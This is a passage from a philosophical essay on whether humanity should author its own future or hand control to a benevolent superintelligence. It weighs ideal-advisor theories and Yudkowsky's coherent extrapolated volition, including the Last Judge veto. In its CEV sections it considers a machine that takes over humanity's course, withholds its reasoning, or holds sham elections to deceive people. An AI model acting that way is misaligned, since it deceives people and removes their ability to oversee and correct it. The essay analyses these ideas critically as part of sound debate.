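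Arneson illustrates the point with five strangers roped together high on a mountain, three of them experienced guides and two of them novices. The novices demand an equal say because the decisions affect everyone equally. Arneson sides with the guides, because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in decisions when doing so makes them worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. He reaches the same conclusion when a wrong turning would mean only broken bones or a night of agony in the cold, and when the descent takes up the climbers' whole lives. He adds that this is not paternalism, because the guides restrict the novices for the sake of the others on the rope.

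It is hard to disagree with him about the steep slope. But the guides' route is better, so his example, unlike the two futures in 2300, tests only whether people would trade a say for safety. The novices might also lose something by not having a say, even if they have no *right* to one. A woman's selling her wedding ring to pay for her child's operation does not show that the ring meant nothing to her. Likewise, someone who would give up control of humanity's course to save 600,000 people a year may still have a *w* above zero.

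Defenders of self-authorship could also dispute the number of deaths attributed to it. The AI in the example is trustworthy and people know it, so they could take its advice. If it told them that a certain vaccine would save 600,000 people, they would presumably use the vaccine. If an epidemic required action within hours, they could authorise the AI in advance to act, then review the arrangement later. Self-authorship leads to more deaths only where people would reject good advice or could not agree to follow it.

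There may be many such cases, because the people who make decisions often don't suffer the consequences. Arneson doubts that democratic voters will accept large sacrifices to protect future generations and the distant poor from climate change, and he thinks this century may bring problems that call for authoritarian solutions. People reflecting ideally on whether to keep self-authorship would have to consider how actual voters behave, even if ideally reflective voters might behave better.

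Lovett and Zuehl don't say how much worse an outcome they would accept to preserve human authorship, but by granting that there are weighty reasons to install the algorithm, they suggest that they would not accept one that was much worse. On reflection, most people who pictured the deaths clearly would probably take a similar view and find that they valued authorship less than they had supposed, though many would still prefer it if it made the outcome no worse.

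### One share in eight billion

The reader who told Yudkowsky that he would never be the main character was making an old point. In 1819 the political writer Benjamin Constant observed that a citizen of a large modern state has too little influence to notice. An equal share in deciding humanity's future would be even smaller. Most people in history had no recognised say even in how their own countries were run, and some of them lived very good lives. So a superintelligence that took over would seem to deprive each person of almost nothing.

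Lovett and Zuehl reply that authorship does not shrink in proportion to a person's own influence. On their account, people share a joint intention when each aims to do something together with the others, plans a part in it that fits the others' plans, and is ready to act if enough of the others are. A player in a vast marching band is a joint author of the music, and adding more players does not make the music less hers. How much a person authors depends on how much the shared intention achieves. But she still needs some influence of her own, because her intention is part of the joint one. If that is right, a person who goes from a tiny share of influence to none loses all of her joint authorship.

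Lovett and Zuehl's account also explains why the inhabitants of the provided future are not its authors even if they like the plan. Authorship requires that their wishes bring the plan about, not just that they would have chosen it. It also requires real alternatives. In Lovett and Zuehl's example, a country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have installed that party anyway if the Communists had won. The voters got the government they chose, but their authorship of it is impaired because they had no real alternative.

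The account works less well for humanity as a whole. Nobody jointly intended the Industrial Revolution, and there has never been a world election. Lovett and Zuehl concede that disagreement reduces joint authorship, that people on the losing side have less of it, and that small communities are often better placed to achieve it. Humanity is the largest and most divided community. Lovett and Zuehl also say that people can author the broad shape of a policy while disputing the details, as Britons agree that the health service should exist while disagreeing about its budget. Humanity has occasionally done something similar, as in the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But much of history happened without any joint intention, so even the self-authored future might have a fairly low *S*.

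Another reply does not depend on having a share. A man who never votes may still want his country to be independent, and someone could likewise want humanity to choose its own course without expecting to influence it. But he has to care about a fact about humanity that may make no difference to how anyone's life goes, and a person who cares only about lives will find this puzzling.

### Guardians against other people

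If humans keep control of their future, a few of them may also take the decisions away from the rest. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* defended the Culture on this ground. The reader argued that some people will always try to overturn an arrangement that benefits everyone in order to benefit themselves, so a human civilisation needs something like the Minds to protect it.

Banks, in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), describes how such protection might work. The Culture has no laws, but a machine called a slap-drone follows a murderer for life to make sure he never kills again. Most megalomaniacs are content with elaborate games where they can rule whatever they like. If one gets his own starship and sets off to become emperor of some backward planet, the Culture's agents follow him and do whatever they think necessary to stop him. Banks told Roberts (2014), in an interview for a study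 of the novels, that our species may be too stupid and aggressive ever to become like the Culture without changing its genes.

The guardian argument is a good reason to have guards, but guards need not choose a civilisation's direction. In Banks's essay, any citizen may propose a referendum on anything, every human and machine citizen has one vote, and machines usually carry out the result. When the Culture faced its greatest war, its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight, and the minority who refused split off and stayed neutral. This is much more self-authorship than Yudkowsky's criticism suggests.

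The essay also gives reasons to doubt how far these powers go. Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers suggest a detour. A guard strong enough to stop every usurper could also stop any reform it disliked, so people would depend on its restraint. If the AI is benevolent, they can rely on that restraint, so they could have its protection and still make their own decisions.

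### What people would do, and whether they would mind

The wish may come partly from a fear of having nothing useful to do. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but worries that machines will also take over solving important problems, leaving people to receive the benefits passively. His preferred remedy is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose goals matter mainly because the participants have adopted them. These pursuits have low stakes but still involve real skill and friendship. Similarly, Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art for pleasure, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better.

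The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world where human effort is unnecessary even in leisure. A drug gives the benefits of exercise, and software furnishes a house more to its owner's taste than the owner could. He thinks much would remain, including pleasure, absorbing experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves. Some purposes would also survive, he thinks, because they require particular people to act, as when a family keeps up its own traditions.

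People who objected to AI rule because they dreaded idleness might drop that objection after reading these books. But someone can have a full life of chess, music and family customs without any influence on what becomes of the galaxy. Bostrom's point about traditions may even support the view that the wish would last. Even excellent decisions made by a machine would not be humanity's own, just as a machine could not keep a widow's promise to her husband for her. It is still disputed whether making those decisions is worthwhile for its own sake.

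In a world like Bostrom's, people could also alter their own minds, so anyone the wish made unhappy could have it removed. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* recommended this to people whose lives would lose their meaning just because a Culture-like society was available. If letting a superintelligence decide saved 600,000 lives a year, a person might choose to have the wish removed out of decency, so as not to resent the arrangement.

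If someone took a pill to remove his wish for self-authorship, that would not discredit the wish, just as a drug that stopped parents from caring about their children would not discredit their care. But his reasons for taking it could tell us how he regarded the wish. A smoker who would take a pill to end his craving regards the craving as a nuisance. A widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief, because she thinks her husband is worth grieving for. To learn which of these the wish for self-authorship resembles, we would have to offer the pill to someone in the provided future who had nothing else to gain by taking it. If he took it just to be rid of a bother, the outcome view would be right about him. But if he would take it only when lives depended on it, he would be giving up something he valued.

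## The case that reflection gives no settled answer: ideal advisors

Offering a person the pill would show how he regards his wish now. He might regard it differently if he knew more, and his final view might depend on what he learned first. In that case, reflection would leave the wish unsettled. Philosophers have debated this possibility for decades, mostly in discussing ideal advisors and a person's own good. Their arguments also apply to the wish for self-authorship, with a few adjustments.

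### From informed desires to informed advice

On a full-information theory, what is good for a person depends on what he would want if he knew everything relevant. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains that its proponents think desires make things good for us rather than merely detecting goodness that was already there. He traces the approach to Mill, who thought we should compare two options by asking people who know both.

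The philosopher Richard Brandt gave an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts known to the science of the day. Brandt thought that desires often go wrong because people absorb them from their culture, generalise from untypical examples, or overvalue what they lacked as children. The wish for self-authorship could have any of these faults. It may come from schools, which teach children to admire wars of independence, or from the example of past despots, none of whom was a trustworthy superintelligence. A person taking Brandt's test would dwell on such facts and see whether the wish survived. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same fact can move people differently depending on how they represent it. For example,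 a person might welcome the provided future when it is described as one where nobody has to argue about Mars any more, but not when it is described as one where nothing anybody says about Mars will change the plan.

The informed person's needs may differ from ours, as with the labourer whose informed self loves proving theorems. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay co-written by the blogger crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. He should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and so has no desire to look. Similarly, someone who knew how every policy would turn out might lose interest in public debate, but that would be weak evidence about whether people who know less should value it.

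For this reason, many philosophers treat the informed self as an advisor rather than a model to imitate. *Facts and values* (Railton 2003, first published in 1986) discusses non-moral goodness, which includes the good of an individual or a group. As Shemmer quotes him, Railton holds that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, made no errors of thought, and never failed to choose suitable means to his ends.

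On the imitation model, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of him would want it for itself. On the advice model, it is good for him if that version, thinking about the actual person's situation, would want him to want it. We can use either model to test the wish for humanity to decide its own future.

The test needs two adjustments. First, it has to ask what a person has reason to want in general, not just what is good for him. Sobel notes that full-information theories usually exclude some informed desires from a person's own good, to allow for knowing self-sacrifice. Someone who wants humanity to choose its course in 2300 may want something that will not benefit him at all. Second, the advisor has to set aside the effects of the wish itself. Otherwise he might tell an inhabitant of the provided future to drop the wish for self-authorship simply because it will make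 him miserable, which would leave open whether self-authorship is worth having.

### What the advisor has to know

Information most clearly changes what people want when it corrects a factual mistake. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but would stop caring about it in that way if he knew it was a simple robot without feelings. The benevolent-AI case leaves less to correct, because everyone in it already knows that the superintelligence is trustworthy and that the outcomes are at least as good. An advisor could still help someone who pictured the future the AI provides as a comfortable prison. After that, most of what remains to learn is what living in each future is like.

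According to crazy88, Sobel argued in 1994 that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, describes a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa disagrees. Tupa thinks that someone who knew the facts about a life could judge it without taking the point of view of the person living it. The wish for self-authorship partly supports him. Who set humanity's course is a fact that people can know without living in the provided future, and they can object to it from outside, just as they object to the experience machine. But without living there, they may not know whether having no say would bother them every day or hardly at all.

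*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* offers a different approach, which evaluates a life by how the person feels about it while leading it and disregards how he would have felt had he never led it. We would then not need an advisor who had lived in both futures, because we could ask the inhabitants of each about their own lives. If both groups were satisfied, we would know that both kinds of life went well, but not whether authorship was worth having.

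### Two orders of experience

Suppose the advisor does need to have lived in both futures. Sobel illustrates the difficulty with a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't experience another as if it were her first. In the same way, an advisor who has lived in one future can't then experience the other as if she hadn't.

Imagine that Ana's informed self spends forty years in each future. In one order, she begins in the self-authored future. She sits for years on the assembly that negotiates the settlement of Mars, loses two votes she cared about, and helps draft the compromise that finally holds. Then she moves to the provided future, where the same cities stand on Mars. She is comfortable and likes her neighbours, but their admiration for the cities reminds her of guests praising a hotel. She advises the actual Ana to go on caring who decides.

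In the other order, she grows up in the provided future. She paints, climbs mountains, raises two children and rarely thinks about Mars. At forty she moves to the self-authored future and joins the same assembly. It seems to her that people are spending thousands of hours arguing their way to a plan she has already seen working, so she advises the actual Ana to stop caring.

By the age of eighty, both advisors know the same facts, have led a life in each future, and have made no logical errors. The one who began in the assembly may still think the other never learned to take responsibility for anything large, and the other may think her counterpart is sentimental about the work of her youth. Both have had transformative experiences, and neither can show that she learned from hers while the other did not.

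A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* mentions a more mechanical way advice could depend on position. People tend to judge changes as gains and losses from where they stand, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose that authorship is worth *w* = 10 to Ana and that the superintelligence would achieve outcomes worth *d* = 12 more than humans would. On a neutral scale, the provided future is better by 2. If losses count double, moving from the self-authored future to the provided one is worth 12 − 20 = −8, and moving the other way is worth 10 − 24 = −14. Each advisor therefore recommends the future she ended up in, which happens whenever neither good is worth more than twice the other.

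The commenter suggests converting gains and losses into one consistent ranking of outcomes. That would deal with this distortion, but it would not reconcile the two Anas, because they disagree about whether self-authorship has any value at all. Their futures match in everything but authorship, so *d* is zero, and doubling the losses would change only how strongly they preferred self-authorship.

Sobel considered a fix in which the advisor lives each life with no memory of the others and recovers all the memories at the end. He objected that suddenly remembering a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. Even if Ana stayed sane, she would remember being sure at one time that authorship mattered and at another that it didn't. She would need a further reason to side with one of her past selves.

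Trusting whichever self had the more powerful experience would not help. The commenter who suggested the consistent ranking also observed that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but that he would not want this to count as a reason to give him any. Both people who have lived comfortably under a superintelligence and people who have enjoyed power on an assembly might resemble the addict.

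The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a single mind could make the comparison. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains that choosing between very different lives means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves a person's tastes as they were. To appreciate life on the assembly fully, an advisor has to feel a lost vote as a defeat, but to appreciate the other life fully, she has to be someone to whom such votes hardly matter. An advisor who could become either kind of person at will might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. A retired minister who now grows roses seems able to appreciate both politics and gardening reasonably well, so Rosati's objection may count only against *full* appreciation.

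Don Loeb, another critic, added in 1995 that learning enough would take many lifetimes, and that the advisor's judgment might change with each new piece of information. Limiting the advisor to the science of the day, as Brandt did, would implausibly make a person's good depend on when he lived. Gwern answers that these human problems need not arise for a sufficiently powerful mind.

### An equal or a god

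Carlsmith suspects that any being with full information would be a kind of god, which worries him. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concept for. It tells him that this is "kind of like happiness" and probably not conscious. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but this version of himself warns him that doing so would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

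A mind like that might tell Ana that authorship is worthless, or that it is worth almost any sacrifice, for reasons no human could follow, so she couldn't check either claim. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. To illustrate this, Norlin says that someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

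Shemmer proposes that an advisor may recommend only what could in principle be justified to the person herself or to somebody she has good reason to trust. Without that, he thinks, advice turns into imposition. He allows an advisor to recommend giving up some autonomy if it can justify the loss. In his example, a man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self would like the man to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from the man's current standpoint. If the facts likewise permit but do not require valuing authorship, neither of Ana's advisors can properly ask her to change her mind. She would keep the wish if she already had it and remain indifferent if she did not, so the result would depend on where she started.

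A very superior advisor might also look down on the people it advised. Sobel worried that it might think its actual self better off dead, just as someone might despise his life after a brain injury because he remembered his life before it. It could find a human election touching but unimportant, as we would find six-year-olds voting on lunch. A commenter replied that an advisor that knew how to become so superior should recommend raising ordinary people to its own level. Yudkowsky similarly wanted people to grow into greater minds and then decide things for themselves. Parents can think their children's decisions foolish and still want them to grow up making decisions, so we can't infer from an advisor's superiority whether it would advise people to keep making their own.

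Carlsmith has more confidence in an advisor who is a "ghost" of himself, not much cleverer than he is. The ghost has unlimited time and patience to travel anywhere in space and history and watch how events would have gone differently. Ana's ghost could watch a thousand versions of each future and describe them in words she understood. This seems a much better guide for a wish that humans already understand. But the ghost would still have to watch the versions in some order, and it might miss considerations that only a more intelligent mind could grasp.

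### Choosing how to reflect

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Similarly, people who believe in an independent truth about whether self-authorship matters can consult an ideal advisor as a more reliable guide to that truth, but people who think its value comes from their own desires need a different reason to consult one.

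Sobel's reason for idealizing is that information lets a person respond to an option as it is. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best should clean her palate between samples and vary the order. She can do this without already knowing the answer, because the precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour. Similarly, if Ana rejects the provided future because she wrongly imagines secret police, she is in a sense objecting to a different future. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reason seems good enough to justify correcting false impressions. It does not obviously justify adding extra empathy or a thousand years of thought, and it cannot settle the disagreement between Ana's two advisors, who have both seen each future accurately.

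Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among the remaining procedures and finds a problem with each. The first is to look for a procedure that is best whatever a person's attitudes are. But facts alone don't settle how she should weigh a strong intuition against a simple principle, so even people seeking reflective equilibrium could reach different equilibria. The second is to use the procedure she now favours, but she may be torn about that too, and she would be treating her present opinions about reflection as if they couldn't be wrong. The third is to use the procedure her idealized self would favour, but she has to know already which idealized self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to holding a vote on the best voting procedure and insisting on using the best procedure for that vote.

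A procedure can very easily win the approval of people who have gone through it, so their approval is at most a minimum requirement. Someone brainwashed into becoming a paperclip maximiser could sincerely describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

This difficulty is especially serious for self-authorship, because a way of reflecting can itself resemble one of the two futures. If people reflect in assemblies they run themselves, they practise joint authorship throughout and may come to treasure it. If a superintelligence instead leads each person through a perfect course of study, they may come to find being well served natural. Both groups could approve of how they had reflected. A mixture of the two methods might be fairer, but somebody would have to decide how to combine them.

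### Whether taking advice gives up authorship

Suppose Ana had one advisor and it gave a clear answer. She might still hesitate to follow it. If she kept or dropped her wish for humanity to author its own future only because the advisor told her to, she would be letting the advisor decide whether humanity should hand over such decisions.

This is less of a paradox while the advisor is imaginary, because wondering what a wiser self would say is one way of thinking for oneself, and nobody loses control by doing it. The conflict becomes practical when a machine works out the advice and acts on it, as Yudkowsky proposed with CEV.

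Carlsmith objects to treating even an imagined, idealized self as the final authority, because he thinks it makes people passive about their own values. If everyone's task is to match what a better-informed self would choose, the better-informed self has the same task, and in the end nobody makes a choice. He concludes that at some point a person has to create her values instead of trying to discover them. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values, since people still have to decide how to respond to facts about what they would want under other conditions.

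This does not prove that humanity should author its future. Ana could listen to several advisors, take full responsibility for choosing among them, and choose the one who recommends the provided future. She would have actively decided what she values, and could then have no further say in humanity's course. Still, if Carlsmith is right, nobody can refute Ana's wish just by showing that some wiser version of her would lack it, because she can question whether that version speaks for her.

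### What agreement would look like

Defenders of full-information theories can accept that no way of reflecting is privileged and still hope that most reasonable ways lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith allows for this, and expects that hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, however much those versions differed about other things. Gwern thinks that critics ask too much by requiring that an ideal judge never err. A reader of Gwern's summary adds that there are clear cases of baldness even though nobody can say exactly where it begins. Crazy88 also distinguishes a definition of a person's good, which has to give the right answer in every case, from a rough guide to it, which does not.

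To test whether ideal advisors agree about self-authorship, we would have to vary everything that might matter: the order in which they live in the two futures, how clever they are, who runs the process, and where the actual people they advise grew up. Suppose 95 of 100 advisors preferred the self-authored future, all else being equal, but the number of yearly deaths they would accept to keep it ranged from none to 600,000. The preference would then be reflectively stable, but its weight would be unsettled. If the advisors instead split evenly, and nearly all of those who had lived in the self-authored future first favoured it, then even whether authorship had value would be unsettled. Advisors who disagreed about authorship in general might still agree that humans should keep a veto.

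Such agreement would be worth little if the people running the test dismissed every dissenting advisor as brainwashed. They would need to decide which procedures were acceptable before they saw the results, as in the blind tastings that Sobel describes. Agreement is also likely to be harder to reach here than in Carlsmith's example of the bricks, because almost nobody wants to eat bricks to begin with, whereas thoughtful people already disagree about self-authorship.

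A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people with firm convictions have something to lose by betting that reasonable ways of reflecting will converge. This was a reply to the argument someone could make that the bet is safe because, if they converge, following them leads to the right answer, and if they do not, no answer is better than another and nothing is lost. A woman who cares deeply about self-authorship might submit to a fairly arbitrary process and come out indifferent to self-authorship. By her present standards that would be a loss, and she would have no assurance that she had learned anything.

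### From one person's advisor to humanity's

Railton's subject includes the good of groups, but humanity has no single mind to inform. We could imagine one advisor who has lived every human life. That makes Rosati's worry much worse, because this advisor would have to appreciate the lives of monks, generals and everyone else and still have a point of view of its own. Or we could give each person an advisor and combine what the advisors recommend.

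Combining them could magnify the effects of order. Suppose that 40% of people would keep the wish whatever order their advisors had lived in, 25% would drop it in either order, and the remaining 35%, like Ana, would keep or drop it depending on the order. Support for self-authorship could then be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Whoever arranged the advisors' experiences could produce a majority on either side without telling anyone anything false.

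If advisors disagree about humanity's future, people can't each get what their own advisor recommends as easily as they could with pizza toppings, though some might settle for controlling only part of space. Since CEV, as Arbital describes it, acts only on wishes that most people would share, a divided result would give the superintelligence no instruction either to rule or to stand aside. Somebody would still have to decide what happens then, and how to count the advisors. Both are large decisions about humanity's course, so people who want humanity to author its future would want humans to make them, while people who had lost that wish would be content to leave them to a machine.

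## Having a machine work out what humanity would want

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have a superintelligence predict what people would want after reflection and act on the prediction. If people would still want to author their own future, the machine should find this out and respect it. But once the machine has acted on its prediction, people may already have lost the chance to decide for themselves, even if the prediction was correct.

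### From Fred's diamond to humanity's wishes

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants the diamond in box B but asks for box A by mistake. A friend could help by opening both boxes and letting Fred look, handing him box B, letting him choose wrongly and learn from it, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Fred gets the diamond in most of these cases, but his part in getting it varies. If the friend opens the boxes, Fred makes an informed choice. If the friend moves the diamond, Fred thinks he chose well, though he would have got it whichever box he asked for. For a whole civilisation, opening the boxes is like giving people good advice and letting them author their own future, while moving the diamond is like providing a future that they believe they made themselves.

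Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is what he asks for, from his volition, which is what he would ask for if he understood better. CEV is meant to find what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster lets people find better solutions, as when someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks sees a simpler way. Being more the people we wished we were removes impulses that people disown, such as Fred's hatred of Steve. Growing up together requires the machine to model how people influence one another, because their wishes might be different if each had matured alone in a padded cell. This matters especially for self-authorship, which is a wish about what people do jointly.

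Three measures describe how clear the result is. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. Ana, whose two advisors disagreed, has a wish with a large spread because it depends on which future her informed self lived in first. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when a man would resent being ruled by a machine but would also be furious if human rulers let his daughter die of something the machine could have prevented. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. He might agree as soon as he heard it, agree only after years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

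Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be cautious about doing what our remote future selves would want done, but to listen carefully to what they would want prevented. Suppose they would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same rule, if they would want to be governed by a machine, that would be weak grounds for installing one, but if they would be horrified at losing control, that would be strong grounds for holding back.

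But Yudkowsky partly withdrew this rule in the same paper. He now distinguished the "initial dynamic", the process that programmers start, from a "Nice Place to Live", the world that people might inhabit afterwards. The initial dynamic only has to find out what people would want in its place, which could be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or a god. He worried that strict rules about agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, so he moved those rules, and the stable background rules that Fun Theory later recommended, to his description of the Nice Place to Live. The initial dynamic might therefore let a strong enough majority change everything at once.

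He also rejected a machine that gave each person their own extrapolated wish. People who began with a collective process could choose to replace it with an individual one, but not the reverse.

### Who could stop the machine

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the programmers must not adjust a running CEV to get results they like, but they may refuse to go ahead. They might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person, to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer. If the programmers could keep checking outcomes and trying again, they would in effect be choosing the future. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

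The Last Judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge who treasured self-authorship might likewise reject a future in which people had, for good reasons, given up control to a machine and were content. The judge would also have a great deal of power for one person. Still, the judge's review is the only point at which an actual human would see the result and decide whether to accept it.

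Arbital describes a further check, in which the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result the machine extrapolates for everyone. If they vote no, the machine tries again, leaving out any extrapolated wishes that would lead a person to disregard others if they had the power to. But the machine would extrapolate the contributors' votes too, so this check is also a prediction.

### What the proposal already assumes

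Keeping humankind in charge of its own destiny is one of seven motives Yudkowsky gives for CEV. He sees it as an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god", even a humane one, though he would prefer such a god to extinction. He expects direct voting to take over eventually. He thinks votes are a bad guide now because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions, but that the two would come to agree as people became wiser. He guesses that, until then, people would want CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them.

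CEV therefore tests whether people would keep the wish for self-authorship, since nothing in the initial dynamic forces them to keep it. But CEV already grants part of that wish, because it treats human wishes as the standard for the future and generally leaves matters to people when they disagree. Someone who cares only about how lives go might ask why the machine doesn't just produce the best lives. Yudkowsky would answer that it can learn what "best" means only by looking at human judgments.

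This does not guarantee that extrapolated humans would still want humanity to author its own future. They could decide that they would rather be served, just as people can freely vote to give up some of their voting power when their country joins a larger union.

### If they agree to govern themselves

Suppose nearly everyone, after extrapolation, wanted humans to decide humanity's future themselves. Yudkowsky says CEV needs no special provision for this case. If people would not want the machine to carry out their extrapolated wishes, it would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down in an orderly way.

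Reflective people who meant to govern themselves might not want the machine to shut down completely, since they would presumably also want protection from the next superintelligence somebody built. They might keep it running for that purpose and make every other decision themselves.

They would be like colonists whose imperial officials leave after concluding that the colonists would, on reflection, want them gone. The colonists govern themselves from then on, but they did not win their independence or even ask for it. For someone who wants humanity to choose its future, this is a small loss compared with what follows.

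The machine might not withdraw even if everyone valued self-authorship. If they all cared more about the better outcomes it could achieve, they would agree to let it act for them, with some regret.

### If they divide

In the earlier example of humanity's advisors, support for self-authorship ranged from 40% to 75%, depending on which of the two futures the advisors had lived in first. Yudkowsky would have the machine calculate the whole range without picking one figure. Where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made, the machine should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". It could still prevent extinction, because both sides would oppose extinction.

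If the machine found too little agreement to act on at all, it should stop, and people should be able to see that it had failed. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. Arbital adds that failure on every question would suggest that the programmers had defined extrapolation badly.

Strength of feeling matters as well as numbers. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the initial dynamic kept this rule, a devoted minority could block a handover that most people mildly favoured.

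Waiting, however, favours people who want self-authorship, because humans go on deciding by default while the machine leaves options open. They get what they want without having won the argument. If direction by the machine would prevent one per cent of deaths, each year of waiting means 600,000 preventable deaths. People who would have accepted the machine's rule could reasonably object to that. But a handover might be impossible to reverse, whereas people who wait can still hand over control later. That is a good reason to wait for a while, though it becomes weaker as the deaths add up.

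### If they agree to be served

CEV would also let extrapolated humanity install a permanent ruler. Yudkowsky guesses that people would instead choose a successor to CEV that includes a bill of rights, but he refuses to write those rights into the initial dynamic because the programmers would then be deciding for everybody.

Actual people might find that their wiser selves had given up a power they still wanted. Yudkowsky thinks that between friends, if a person has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He applies different precautions to a superintelligence, which may let a prediction of future horror outweigh a present vote. He also writes, "If we scream, the rules change", so present protest would count for something, but it is unclear how much it would count against a prediction that the protesters would later be glad.

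The protesters would also be unable to argue with the machine. Yudkowsky thinks it should not debate with people or show them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. He denies that CEV has moral authority and says that nobody is obliged to change their opinions to match it. Withholding its reasoning and refusing to debate are meant to protect independent thought, but they would make it harder for people to find out whether the machine had misjudged them.

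*Position* (2026) also objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". The machine is constrained only by what idealized people would want, so it would deceive actual people if their idealized selves approved of some kindly deception. If those idealized selves knew that their actual selves would be miserable without control, they might well approve of the machine holding elections that changed nothing. *Position* would rule this out by making honesty a fixed limit, whatever anybody wanted. That would at least let people know that they had lost control.

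### How likely they are to agree

Yudkowsky argues that we can expect some agreement because hatreds between hostile groups cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Wishes for self-authorship would conflict if each nation wanted its own people to decide the future. They would reinforce one another if every nation wanted humanity to decide, at least until someone had to choose which institution represents humanity.

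In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith describes the claim that human values would converge on reflection as a strong and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. People who worry about AI often argue that a machine could end up with many different values as it made them consistent, because facts about the world do not correct a choice of ultimate goals. Carlsmith asks why this should not also be true of humans, whose motives are messy and conflicting. Humans have similar bodies and brains and much the same upbringing, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make their values converge. Borrowing from the blogger Scott Alexander, he compares human values to train lines that share stations in the middle of the network but end in towns far apart.

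People who agree about familiar political cases may disagree about rule by a benevolent AI. In ordinary politics, people who value self-rule and people who value only good outcomes can both oppose a dictator, because dictators usually govern badly. They never have to find out which of the two they care about more. A trustworthy superintelligence would make them choose between self-rule and better outcomes, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after extrapolation.

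Others object to making agreement the aim. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises CEV for suggesting that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for AI that serves many people with different goals, and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. The first criticism is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who allows for lasting disagreement, but it applies to anyone who expects CEV to give a clear answer about self-authorship.

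A machine could also produce an answer without full agreement. crazy88 and a co-author describe a parliamentary model, based on an idea of Bostrom's, in which the machine simulates many versions of a person who have developed along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade. No single version has to live every life, so Ana's two advisors would both have seats. The one who cared intensely about authorship might secure a human veto by conceding something else.

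This is a sensible way to act on a divided mind, but the result would depend on which versions got seats. crazy88 notes that if most of a person's possible lives would drive him insane, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad". The parliament would also show only what terms Ana's possible selves would accept, not whether she values authorship.

Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that CEV has free parameters, including whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital favours everyone now alive, as the simplest group for people to agree on. One commenter there replied that others could argue for everyone who has ever lived, for future generations, or for weighting people by their present influence. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. The programmers would have to choose who counts as the "humanity" that authors its own future before the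 machine could predict anything.

### Whether a correct prediction is a decision

Samantha Atkins, an early reader of Yudkowsky's proposal, asked why humanity should not improve itself and solve its own problems instead of receiving an alien gift. Yudkowsky replied that the machine's makers and donors were human and intended it to fix things, so humanity would be solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". This is unconvincing, because a small project would be acting on humanity's behalf without most people taking part.

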